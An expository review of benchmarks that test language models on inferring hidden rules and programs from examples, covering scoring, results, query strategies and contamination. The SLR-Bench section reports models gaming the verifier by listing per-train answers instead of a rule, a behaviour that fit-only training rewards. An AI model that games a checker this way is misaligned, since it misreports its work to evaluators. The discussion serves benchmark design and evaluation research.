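- *Compatibility* is 1 if the rules reproduce every example shown, and 0 otherwise.
- *Recall* is the share of the true rules that appear in the answer.
- *Precision* is the share of the answer's rules that are true rules, so redundant rules lower it.

Some possible answers to the bab item show how the scores differ.

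| Answer | Compatibility | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| b becomes a after ba | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| b becomes a after ba, and also after bba | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| b becomes a after a | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| b becomes a after aba, and also after bba | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last answer differs from the first because its two rules require an a or a b before ba, so neither applies to bab, where nothing comes before ba. Hua and colleagues overlook this in their example of a verbose description. They say that changing a to b after ab or bb is the same function as changing it after b, but the two give different outputs for the string ba.

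This is also why the shortest rule set is unique in the first family. Longer conditions can't replace a shorter one, because they miss strings that begin with the shorter condition. But the uniqueness depends on the notation. With four letters, "after any letter except a" takes three rules here, and it would take only one in a language with a word for "except".

### Six models and a wider window

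Hua and colleagues varied the window k, the size of the alphabet, the number of rules and the number of examples, and generated ten functions for each setting. The table shows the first family with k = 4, four letters, three rules and twice the minimum number of examples.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.3% | 59.6% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 36.7% | 22.1% | 0% |
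| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.3% | 0% |

A compatibility of 10% means o3-mini found a rule set that fitted the examples for one function in ten. A model that finds most of the rules still scores zero on a function if one rule is missing or wrong.

Window size (k) made the most difference. With four letters and three rules, o3-mini's compatibility was 90% at k = 2, 80% at k = 3 and 10% at k = 4. The effect of alphabet size was less clear. At k = 4 with three rules, o3-mini scored 20% with two letters, 50% with three and 10% with four, but these differences may be mostly noise because each setting had only ten functions. When Hua and colleagues used five letters and four or five rules, o1-mini and o3-mini had zero compatibility in 22 of 24 combinations of model, family and setting.

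The examiner can keep raising these numbers, but the prompts soon become very long. There are 340 non-empty strings of up to four letters from an alphabet of four, and 3,905 strings of up to five letters from an alphabet of five. A model that fails on the second set may have trouble keeping track of thousands of examples, which is a different weakness from poor induction.

Compatibility fell steeply as Hua and colleagues added new examples, and was close to zero at four or five times the minimum number. Repeating the original examples lowered it much less, so the length of the prompt can't be the main cause. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "not robustly inductive", because more data should make the function clearer. Another possible reason for the drop is that the minimum sample in the first family already contains every short string, so each new example is longer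 and can involve several changes at once. A careful solver would look at the short strings first, but these models may not have.

Not every test shows this decline. *MatheMagic* (2025), which also has models infer a rule from examples, reports that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73.3% with eight examples to 87.2% with 512. GPT-4o-mini, which is about as old as the models in InductionBench, also improved, from 40.3% to 47.2%.

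Published algorithms already solve these items, so a model that can run code could implement one and get a perfect score without doing the induction itself. Hua and colleagues anticipate this and offer versions of the test that withhold the family and the window, as well as a harder family that no known algorithm can reliably learn from finite samples. But the examples in these versions are no longer guaranteed to determine the answer, and that guarantee was the main reason for using such simple functions.

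### Worlds of dalpists and gergits

*Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) uses facts about invented categories instead of letters. A program builds a tree of categories in which each category has two or three subcategories, down to a chosen height. It gives every category three properties and three members, and then hides some of the facts. It then generates observations that the hidden facts would explain and translates everything into English. The members have ordinary names like Amy, but the categories have made-up names so that facts about real animals can't help a model.

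In one world, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist. The solver learns that all three are rainy and has to explain why. The hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy. In other items, the hidden fact is about an individual, such as "Pamela is a gergit", or is a link between two categories.

An answer is *weakly correct* if it explains every observation, and *strongly correct* if it matches the hidden facts exactly. Sun and Saparov also measure quality, which is zero for an answer that leaves any observation unexplained. Otherwise it is

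quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hidden fact)

where a use is an appearance in the proof of an observation. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs, one for each person, so the denominator here is 3.

| Answer | Uses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Dalpists are rainy | 3 | 1 |
| Dalpists are rainy, rompuses are rainy | 3, 1 | 0.67 |
| Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy, Jerry is rainy | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
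| Dalpists are wumpuses, wumpuses are rainy | 3, 3 | 1 |

The first three scores are sensible, but the last answer gets full marks despite inventing an unnecessary category. Each of its two hypotheses appears in all three proofs, so the average stays at 3. The formula penalizes hypotheses that explain little, but it counts an unnecessary step that appears in every proof the same as a necessary one. Only strong accuracy would mark this answer wrong.

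Sun and Saparov defend the measure with a Bayesian argument. If theories with fewer basic facts are always more probable, the most probable explanation is the one that adds the fewest new facts, and they argue that such explanations score higher on quality. They call this assumption mild, but philosophers dispute the same claim about simplicity in the case of Solomonoff's prior.

They also compared the measure with human judgment. Three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering each chose the best of three explanations for 100 items. The measure agreed with the majority on 79% of items, compared with 51% for choosing the shortest text. The raters were instructed to choose the most concise explanation that accounted for the observations, so the result shows that the measure captures conciseness fairly well, but not that people would prefer concise explanations without that instruction.

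### Taller trees

The first version of the study tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, all five scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the trees grew. At height 4, Gemma 3 was weakly correct on nearly half of the items about an individual's category but on only about 10% of those about links between categories.

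Worlds with several hidden facts were much harder. From height 1 to height 2, the average number of facts given rises from 9 to 14, and the average number hidden rises only from 3.0 to 3.5. Yet every model except GPT-4o dropped from above 80% to below 50%. At height 4, with about 47 facts given and between six and seven hidden, all models were still weakly correct at least 20% of the time, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

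A weak accuracy of 20% is worse than it sounds, because a solver could reach 100% by copying out every observation. Sun and Saparov count an observation as a valid, though poor, explanation of itself. That solver's quality score would be about a third, since each hidden fact explains roughly three observations. The models sometimes did copy observations, but they also gave wrong explanations, such as claiming that all mammals are cats when the hidden fact was that all cats are mammals.

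Eight worked examples improved strong accuracy and quality at heights 3 and 4 when they came from trees of the same height, but made no significant difference when they came from the simplest trees.

### Newer models and rules that only fit

Hua and colleagues' results stop at o3-mini, from early 2025, but two similar tests cover later models. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) presents the solver with several small worlds of up to 12 objects. Objects can have either of two properties and can point to one another in two ways. Some objects in each world are labelled, and the solver has to find one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. For example, the formula might pick out an object if everything it points to in the first way itself points to something in the second way.

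The generator starts from a hidden formula and adds worlds that rule out likely alternatives from a pool of about 1,500. This doesn't guarantee that only the hidden formula fits, or that it is the shortest one that does. Batzoglou therefore reports how often a model's formula fits, and how often it fits and is at most 25 symbols longer than the hidden one. The table gives results for the 375 problems in which the solver can see every fact.

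| Model | Fits every world | Fits and is not much longer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 score equally well when formula length is ignored, but not when it counts. Gemini 3.5 Flash then scores higher than both, because almost all of its correct formulas are short. A conventional search program with up to 30 minutes per problem found a fitting formula for 65.9% of the problems, more than any of the language models.

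The other test, SLR-Bench, has 1,000 generated tasks in which the solver has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". According to the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, GPT-5 solved all the tasks in the two easier tiers, 77% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. Gemini 3 Flash solved 54% of the hard ones.

Some models gave a list instead of a rule, stating that train 1 goes east, train 2 goes west and so on. GPT-5 Nano did this on 368 of the 1,000 tasks at medium reasoning effort, compared with four for GPT-5. To detect such lists, the examiners rename the trains and run the same answer again. A list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist, while a real rule still works. In training experiments, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that rewarding models for fit alone led them to produce such lists, and that adding the renaming check eliminated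 them.

Neither test has results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear how far these models are from a perfect score on the hardest tasks.

### Should a correct but longer answer lose marks?

Batzoglou's results are the best argument for a penalty. Each problem came with five extra worlds that the solver never saw, labelled by the hidden formula. GPT-5.4's formulas matched 92.6% of these worlds when they were at most one symbol longer than the hidden formula, and 24.8% when they were longer. Long answers might be more common on hard problems, so Batzoglou also compared different models' answers to the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the hidden formula. Compact answers matched 86.9% of the new worlds, and bloated ones 12.5%.

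Most of the long formulas were therefore rival rules that fitted the worlds shown by treating them case by case, and failed on other worlds. Renaming the objects would not have exposed them, because formulas in this test can't mention objects by name. A length limit is an easy way to catch many of them.

Another reason Sun and Saparov want concise answers is their worry that a model used as a scientific assistant could explain each observation separately and miss the general principle behind them. Someone who says that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy has explained everything seen so far but can't predict whether gergits are rainy.

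However, a longer answer can be just as true. Adding "after bba" to the rule for bab doesn't change the result for any string, because the first rule already covers that case. The lost precision therefore measures only how concisely the solver wrote the rule. Caution can also make an answer longer. Nobody has observed a gergit in the world of dalpists, so the claim that all dalpists are rainy goes beyond the evidence. It is the right answer because the generator tends to hide facts about whole categories. Similarly, short formulas do well in Batzoglou's test partly because the hidden formulas come from a library of about 200 fairly simple templates.

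It also matters whether solvers know that length counts. Solvers in InductionBench are told to find the smallest set of rules. In their published sample prompts, Sun and Saparov ask only for hypotheses that explain all the observations, so a model that added a redundant hypothesis still followed its instructions. Batzoglou did not systematically test whether asking for compact formulas would change the results.

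Where long answers make different predictions, the examiner can test those predictions directly on held-out worlds. This exposes case-by-case formulas without penalizing a long formula that is right everywhere. Held-out worlds are less useful when many formulas fit the examples. In another part of Batzoglou's test, the solver's formula must fit some worlds and not fit a few others. GPT-5.4 solved 79% of these problems, but even its short formulas matched only 12.1% of the new worlds that they should have fitted. Many different short formulas satisfied the conditions, and neither a length limit nor a better solver could have identified the one the generator used.

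## CodeARC and WILT: letting the test-taker choose the examples

Some tests let the solver request more examples when several programs fit the ones it has. The solver chooses an input, sees what the hidden function returns, and can discard every program that would have returned something else. Finding informative examples is therefore part of the task, whereas InductionBench provides a characteristic sample.

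### Good and bad questions

Suppose a solver has seen 1, 2, 4 and is considering two rules, doubling and the cubic polynomial whose next terms are 8 and 15. Asking for the fourth term can't distinguish them, because both rules give 8. The fifth term is 16 under doubling and 15 under the polynomial, so asking for it rules out at least one.

No number of questions can rule out every rival function, but a solver that chooses its own questions can test the rivals it finds plausible. With a fixed set of examples, it depends on the examiner having anticipated those rivals.

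The psychologist Peter Wason studied how people choose such questions in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts his experiment. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and learned that they obeyed a hidden rule. They then proposed other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each obeyed the rule. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order. Of 29 participants, 6 got it right at their first attempt and 21 eventually did.

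The task is hard because 2, 4, 6 suggests a narrower rule than the true one, such as even numbers going up by two. Someone who believes this and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but doesn't learn which rule is right because both allow that sequence. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, which would show that the guess is too narrow.

Testing examples that fit your own guess, a habit psychologists called confirmation bias, is not always a mistake. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) describes a 1987 analysis by Klayman and Ha. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. The habit fails completely only when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because every example that fits the guess then gets a yes, and the solver doesn't know whether the guess is narrower.

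### WILT: thirty tests and one guess

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turns Wason's task into a test for language models. The hidden rule takes three numbers and returns true or false. The model gets no starting example, but it can try up to 30 triples before its one chance to state the rule as a short Python function. The 50 rules range from "each number is smaller than the next" to "the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third".

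A program marks the answer correct only if the answer agrees with the hidden rule on every triple tested. The tests cover about 64,000 triples of whole numbers from −20 to 20, 10,000 random triples of decimals from −200 to 200, and a few triples the researchers chose by hand.

The hand-picked triples are few but important, because the automatic comparisons can miss a wrong answer. One hidden rule accepts three increasing numbers if the last is at most 1 larger than the first. No three whole numbers satisfy it, and a random triple does so only about three times in a million. A model that answered "always false" would therefore match the hidden rule on every automatic comparison about 97% of the time.

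Banatt and colleagues also measured the complexity of the models' answers in three ways, none of which affects the score. They counted the operators in the function and the characters in its text. When either the answer or the hidden rule accepts every triple that the other does, they also divided the number of triples the answer accepts by the number the hidden rule accepts. For example, with numbers from 1 to 5, "strictly increasing" accepts 10 triples and "never decreasing" accepts 35. A model that answered "strictly increasing" when the hidden rule was "never decreasing" would have a ratio of 10/35, or about 0.29. The researchers read a ratio below 1 as a sign of an overly complex answer, but these two rules have the same number of operators, so the ratio measures how narrow a rule is more than how complicated it is.

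Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 20 models in 2024, found 14 of the 50 rules, or 28%. The scores are now out of date, but the way models failed is still instructive. When the hidden rule was "no number is larger than the one before it", OpenAI's o1-preview tried five triples of equal numbers, such as (1, 1, 1), and got "true" each time. It also tried four triples that end higher than they start, such as (2, 3, 6), and got "false" each time. It answered that all three numbers must be equal. Both rules fit all nine results. Testing (3, 2, 1) would have separated them, and the model still had 21 tests left.

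Choosing inputs and drawing conclusions from the results turned out to be partly separate skills. OpenAI's o1-mini found 13 rules when it ran its own tests. Given the triples and results that ChatGPT-4o had collected, it found 19, more than any model found with its own tests.

Banatt and colleagues consider WILT resistant to memorisation because every game starts from the same instructions, which reveal nothing about the rule. But they published all 50 rules. A model that had learned the list would only have to work out which of the 50 it was facing, and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 64 possibilities.

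### Newer versions of Wason's game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a starting triple that fitted at least four plausible rules. The models could run up to 45 tests and state a new guess before each one. A model succeeded if any of its guesses was right. With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for a small Qwen model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that tested against their own guesses more often tended to succeed more often.

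Prompts that encouraged models to test against their own guesses, such as by asking for a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for the six models that reasoned before answering. That is decent evidence that the choice of questions matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% when it switched to reasoning before answering, even though it tested against its own guesses much less.

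FalsifyBench replaces numbers with categories, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. The model might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and have to discover that the rule is "animals", not "vertebrates". GPT-5.2 did best, solving 75% of 100 games. But those games have only five hidden rules: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. Training a model on them could teach it to try those five categories first, which would raise its score without improving how it tests hypotheses.

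### CodeARC: questions about Python functions

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to ordinary code. The test has 1,114 hidden Python functions, taken from three existing collections of programming problems. The solver starts with ten examples and can choose further inputs until it has seen 30 examples in all. It then tries to write a program that behaves like the hidden function on every input.

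The solver can also submit a program for differential testing, in which software runs the program and the hidden function on the same inputs and looks for one where their outputs differ. If the software finds one, the solver receives that input with both outputs and can revise its program. The solver can use this test twice. A counterexample is usually more useful than the answer to an ordinary question, because the software has access to both programs and searches for an input on which the submitted one fails.

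One version of the test shows the solver the function's name, and the other replaces every name with `solution`. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of 18 models, scoring 52.7% when names were hidden.

| Model | Solved, names shown | Solved, names hidden | Examples seen, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% | 20.3 |
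| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 4.8% | 29.3 |

Every model did worse without function names, and the ranking hardly changed. A name like `is_palindrome` almost reveals the answer, so it's surprising that the strongest models lost only six or seven points. Perhaps they could usually tell from the examples what a function was for. They may also have recognised some functions, because the three collections are public and the code could have been in their training data.

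Ten examples are often not enough to identify the hidden function. Wei and colleagues found that o3-mini's first program for each problem reproduced the ten starting examples 67.6% of the time but passed differential testing only 38.9% of the time. In more than a quarter of the problems, then, the model had written a program that fit the examples but computed a different function.

Choosing inputs helped less than this gap might suggest. Across both versions, o3-mini solved 51.3% of the problems when it could see only the ten starting examples, and 56.1% when the limit was 30. In both cases the model could also learn from counterexamples, which may have given it much of the information it would otherwise have gotten from its own questions.

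### What a pass proves

No differential tester can be perfect. For any program M that needs no input, we can write a function that returns 1 for the number n if M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This function is equivalent to one that always returns 0 if and only if M never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Testing can't settle the question either, because if M halts after a million steps, the two functions agree on every smaller n.

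A failure in CodeARC is conclusive, because anyone can run both programs on the counterexample and see the difference. A pass means only that the testing software didn't find a difference, so the success rate is an upper bound on the share of functions that a model has reproduced exactly.

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same tester. Mokav, one of the two tools Wei and colleagues used, has a language model write the test inputs. If solvers become much more capable than that model, their remaining mistakes may be too subtle for it to find, and wrong programs would pass. The tester would then set a ceiling on what the test can measure, even though no human is involved.

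Random testing would be weaker still. If a program is wrong on one input in a thousand, 64 random inputs miss the error 94% of the time. But a tester that searches for differences can also find ones that nobody cares about. In one case Wei and colleagues describe, the hidden function checks whether all the items in a collection are different. A model wrote a program that compared the items in pairs, which worked on the examples. The tester then tried items that Python can't store in a set, and the hidden function crashed while the model's program did not. To pass, the model had to rewrite its program so that it crashed too, although many programmers would prefer the first version.

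The same problem appears on a larger scale in *ProgramBench*, where Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ask models to rebuild whole applications. The model gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to write code that behaves the same way. There are 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, and nearly 249,000 hidden tests. In May 2026, no model passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result would not prove equivalence. Their tests for the PHP interpreter, for instance, run only about 62% of its lines of code.

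### Choosing the most informative question

CodeARC leaves the choice of inputs to the model's judgment. In November 2026, Chan and Cotterell published a method that calculates which input to ask about. It uses a language model as a prior over programs, since a language model assigns a probability to any piece of code.

The language model first writes 64 programs from the starting examples. The method runs these on 64 possible inputs, groups programs whose outputs all match, and drops those that don't fit the examples. The rest start with equal weights, because the language model has already written the likelier programs more often. The method then queries the input with the highest expected information gain, discards the programs that the answer contradicts, and repeats. If too few programs survive, the language model writes new ones from all the examples seen so far. The method weights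 each new program by its prior probability divided by the probability the model gave it in this round. It stops when one group has more than half of the total weight, and returns a program from that group.

For programs without randomness, the expected gain from a question depends only on how evenly it divides the weight among the possible answers. If P(y) is the total weight of the programs that would answer y, the gain in bits is

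−Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

Suppose four rules fit the sequence 1, 2, 4. Doubling has a weight of 1/2, adding 1 and then one more each time has 1/4, and the cubic polynomial and the repeating block have 1/8 each.

| Question | Doubling | Adding | Cubic | Repeating | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third term | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Fourth term | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1.30 bits |
| Fifth term | 16 | 11 | 15 | 2 | 1.75 bits |

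The method would ask for the fifth term, which identifies the right rule among the four whatever the answer is.

Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the starting weight of the hidden function's group, with p at most one half. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits, the method stops after at most

⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With one bit per answer and a starting weight of one in a million, that is 19 questions. But the method may stop at the wrong program. This happens if a wrong group had more weight than the right one at the start and fits every answer received. A prior that strongly favours a rival rule can therefore end the questioning before anything exposes the mistake.

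Tests of the method on CodeARC used six small open models and hid the function names. The baseline was the same model choosing its own inputs, as in the original test. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, and models needed up to 10.5 fewer examples, but these two maximums came from different models and settings.

| Model | Starting examples | Accuracy, own questions | Accuracy, new method | Examples seen, own questions | Examples seen, new method |
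|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 10 | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

Choosing better questions accounts for little of the gain in accuracy. With one starting example, Olmo3-7B solved 6% of the problems by itself. It solved 16% when it wrote 112 programs and returned one from the largest group, still without asking any questions. The full method solved 24%, as did a version that picked its questions at random. Compared with random choice, choosing the most informative question reduced the number of examples used per problem from 7.1 to 5.9.

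The prior limited accuracy. Depending on the model, the method settled on a wrong program in 34% to 63% of runs, and in another 13% to 49% the language model had written no program that fitted all the answers. Stronger models would presumably reduce both kinds of failure. Neither CodeARC study includes the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far below a perfect score they would fall.

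### Is query count a scale without a ceiling?

Wei and colleagues report the number of examples each model used as a secondary measure, after correctness. This number might still separate systems once they all solve every function. ARC-AGI-3 similarly counts actions. The number wouldn't need to be compared with a human's, because information theory sets a minimum for how many examples are needed.

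Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, work out this minimum for several kinds of hidden function. If there are H candidate functions and each answer can take Y different values, then in the worst case any solver needs at least

log₂ H / log₂ Y

questions, rounded up. One of their tasks hides an electronic circuit with four inputs and eight gates. About a trillion circuits are possible, and each answer shows the output of all eight gates, which is eight bits. Since log₂ of a trillion is about 40, no solver can be sure of identifying the circuit in fewer than five questions.

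So query count has a ceiling for any given set of items. Two systems that both reach the minimum number of questions get the same score, however much they differ otherwise. A cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed symbol has a minimum of one question, because the solver can submit the whole alphabet at once. The examiner can raise the minimum by enlarging the family of functions, but it grows slowly. If each answer still provides eight bits, a family of a trillion trillion circuits raises the minimum from five questions to ten.

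In 2025, models were well short of this limit. Yin and colleagues compared runs in which three strong models received each answer immediately with runs in which they received all the answers at the end. Scores were about the same, so the models were apparently not using earlier answers to choose better questions. On one circuit, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, and then got every test question wrong. Yin and colleagues call this strategy inefficient, but their own proof that a few questions are enough for simple circuits uses almost the same procedure. The model's questions may have been reasonable, and the failure may have been in interpreting the answers.

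For programs in general, the formula gives no finite minimum because there are infinitely many candidates. The examiner then needs a prior over the candidates to define how many questions an ideal solver would take on average, and nobody can calculate that number for long programs. A best possible score would exist but be unknown, like the length of the shortest program in the KoLMogorov Test.

A function that takes more questions to identify also doesn't necessarily require more ability. For example, suppose a function returns 1 for a single secret 40-digit number and 0 for everything else. Finding the number could take about 10^40 questions, and a brilliant solver would have no advantage over one that guessed at random.

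The average number of tests can also mislead. Claude 3 Haiku averaged the fewest tests per rule in WILT, 6.8, because it stopped testing early, and it found only one of the 50 rules. Averaging over only the solved items creates a different bias, since a stronger solver also solves harder items, which take more questions.

A model may also ask few questions because it already knows the likely answers. In Chan and Cotterell's bound, the number of questions falls as the starting weight of the hidden function rises, and training on a test's functions raises that weight. A model that recognises one of CodeARC's functions from the ten starting examples needs no questions, so it would appear to be the most efficient experimenter.

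## PBEBench and FindStatBench: fresh items and contamination

PBEBench generates new hidden functions for every test, which guards against contamination because a model can't recognise a function that nobody has used before. FindStatBench takes its functions from a public mathematical catalogue, so they may already be in models' training data.

### Rules applied in order

PBEBench comes from historical linguistics, where researchers reconstruct the sound changes that turned the words of an old language into those of a modern one. The order of the changes can affect the result. *PBEBench* (Naik, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Tusom word for "snail", which comes from an older form *liŋ*. Tusom dropped the final *ŋ* and then changed the final *i* to a different vowel. In the opposite order, the vowel change would not have applied, because the *i* was still followed by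 *ŋ*, and the modern word would be *li*.

In the test, the solver receives pairs of invented words and has to write a list of replacement rules, called a cascade, that turns the first word of each pair into the second. Each rule works like find-and-replace in a text editor. For example, a cascade might replace "c" with "wa" and then "aw" with "k", which turns "cwb" into "wawb" and then "wkb". With the rules swapped, the result is "wawb", because "cwb" contains no "aw" when the rule for "aw" runs.

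The generator picks random words of two to six letters and adds rules one at a time. For each rule, it takes the text to replace from the words as changed by the earlier rules, so the rule has something to act on. It picks the replacement at random. It drops rules that change nothing and rejects items that duplicate earlier ones. Naik and colleagues can set the alphabet, the number of word pairs, the length of the strings and the number of rules. They also control whether one rule creates text that another acts on, as in the "cwb" example, or destroys it.

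The smaller version, PBEBench-Lite, has 1,008 items with five word pairs and two to five rules each. The full version has 50 word pairs and up to 20 rules per item, and extra sets have 25 and 30 rules.

The examiner's software marks an answer by running the proposed cascade on the words shown. Any cascade that gives the right outputs passes, as long as it keeps to a maximum number of rules and uses no string longer than three letters. There are no held-out words, so a rival cascade that differs from the hidden one can still get full credit. For example, replacing "cw" with "wk" turns "cwb" into "wkb", as the hidden cascade does, but leaves "cb" unchanged, where the hidden cascade gives "wab". Both answers pass if no word shown reveals the difference. In PBEBench-Lite, the average rule changes fewer than two of the five words, so there must be many such rivals. The solver never loses marks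 for an ambiguous item, but a pass shows only that its rules fit the words shown.

GPT-5 solved 72.4% of PBEBench-Lite, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 62.5%. On the full version, their scores fell steeply as the cascades grew.

| Rules in the hidden cascade | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 84% |
| 15 | not reported | about 50% |
| 20 | 44% | 5% |
| 25 | 14% | not tested |
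| 30 | 5% | not tested |

GPT-5 had one attempt at each ten-rule item and four at each longer one, while gpt-oss-120b had 32 at every item. An item counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Difficulty depends on more than the number of rules. GPT-5 did better on ten-rule cascades in the full version than on the much shorter ones in PBEBench-Lite, perhaps because rules interfere with each other less when there are 52 letters instead of 17. It could also write up to 65,536 tokens per answer in the full version, compared with 8,192 in PBEBench-Lite. These results don't include today's leading models, so it is unknown where their scores would start to fall.

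Naik and colleagues call the test "inherently resistant to data contamination and saturation" because they can always generate new items and longer cascades. New items stop a model from relying on remembered answers. But the generator's code is meant to be public, and a model can be trained for a test without seeing its items.

### A public catalogue of functions

*FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026), released in July 2026, has 2,329 tasks from FindStat, an online catalogue of functions on combinatorial objects such as permutations and graphs. The function returns a whole number in 1,993 tasks and another object in the other 336. The model receives a description of the function in words and up to five examples, and writes a Python program. The benchmark tests these programs on about 5.5 million held-out inputs in total. Since the description states the rule, the tasks require less induction than PBEBench.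 Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eleven models tested, solving 49.3% of the tasks completely, but these did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The held-out answers are on FindStat's public pages, so a model could have seen them in training. To use them, it would need to write a large table into its program, and Dan found no such tables in the programs from the four commercial models.

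It is harder to rule out that a model already knows the function. Removing FindStat's name and reference numbers from the prompts lowered one model's score by only about one percentage point, but the model could still have recognised the mathematical description. The four commercial models' rates of complete solutions were 10 to 13 percentage points lower on 298 tasks whose pages had been updated between 2024 and 2026 than on the whole test. These functions may have been less familiar or just harder, and an updated page can also describe an old function.

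### Perfect scores without examples

Dan also varied the number of examples for one model, Qwen3-235B, on 199 of the tasks. On three well-known functions, the model wrote a perfect program from the description alone and a bad one when it was also given five examples.

| Function | Correct outputs, no examples | Correct outputs, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate of a partition | 100% | 0.06% |
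| A map that rearranges permutations by their cycles | 100% | 1.12% |
| A map from parking functions (a type of number sequence) to permutations | 100% | 12.67% |

A partition writes a whole number as a sum, such as 4 + 2 + 1. Its conjugate is found by drawing rows of four, two and one dots and counting the dots in each column, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. The model wrote the standard short program for this when it was given no examples, but when it was given five, it wrote a program that deleted parts of its own result as it ran. That program failed on all five examples, so the model had not found a different rule that fitted them.

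Dan concludes that examples can "crowd out internalised mathematical knowledge". On this reading, the description reminded the model of an algorithm it already knew, while the examples led it to try to work out the rule afresh, and it did this badly. Its perfect score would be little evidence of its ability to infer functions.

That is plausible, but the conjugate is also easy to program from its definition, so the model may have followed the description without remembering the function. An examiner could test this with equally simple functions that nobody has published. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from a handful of programs by one model, and one programming error can spoil almost every output. Over all 199 tasks, five examples lowered the share of correct outputs from 63.1% to 49.1% but raised the share of fully solved tasks from 35.2% to 38.7%. The two measures disagree because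 one of the three functions has more than 61,000 held-out inputs, so it strongly affects the share of correct outputs.

### Four kinds of exposure

A model's training can give it an advantage on a program induction test through exposure to:

- *the item*, if it has seen the same question, perhaps with its answer;
- *the template*, if it has seen other items of the same form, such as word pairs linked by replacement rules;
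- *the generator*, if it has learned which rules tend to come up, by reading the code or training on its output;
- *the underlying function*, if it knows the function from somewhere else, as with the conjugate of a partition.

Most contamination checks look only for copies or close matches of the test items. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes an audit of about six million training and validation examples for exact copies of test questions, shared runs of 13 tokens and paraphrases. It explicitly treats related tasks as a separate matter. A model could train on a million PBEBench items and still pass such an audit, as long as none of them closely matched the test items.

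The usual safeguards also protect mainly against exposure to the item.

| Safeguard | Item | Template | Generator | Underlying function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | Yes, if repeats are rare | No | No | No |
| Private seeds | Yes, until the items leak | No | No | No |
| Renaming | Partly | No | No | Only if the name gives it away |
| New languages | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

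A seed is the number that starts a generator's random choices. Anyone with the code and the seed can reproduce the test exactly. Keeping the seed private prevents this, but developers can still train on items generated from other seeds. The test items may also leak during testing. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that the semi-private ARC tasks carry this risk, because testing a commercial model involves sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

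Renaming and similar changes make memorised answers less useful. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a small model on the items of CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The model scored lower on altered versions of the items than on the originals, and with one method of altering them the training made almost no difference to its score. But renaming a function doesn't stop a model from recognising it from its values, such as doubling from 1, 2, 4, 8.

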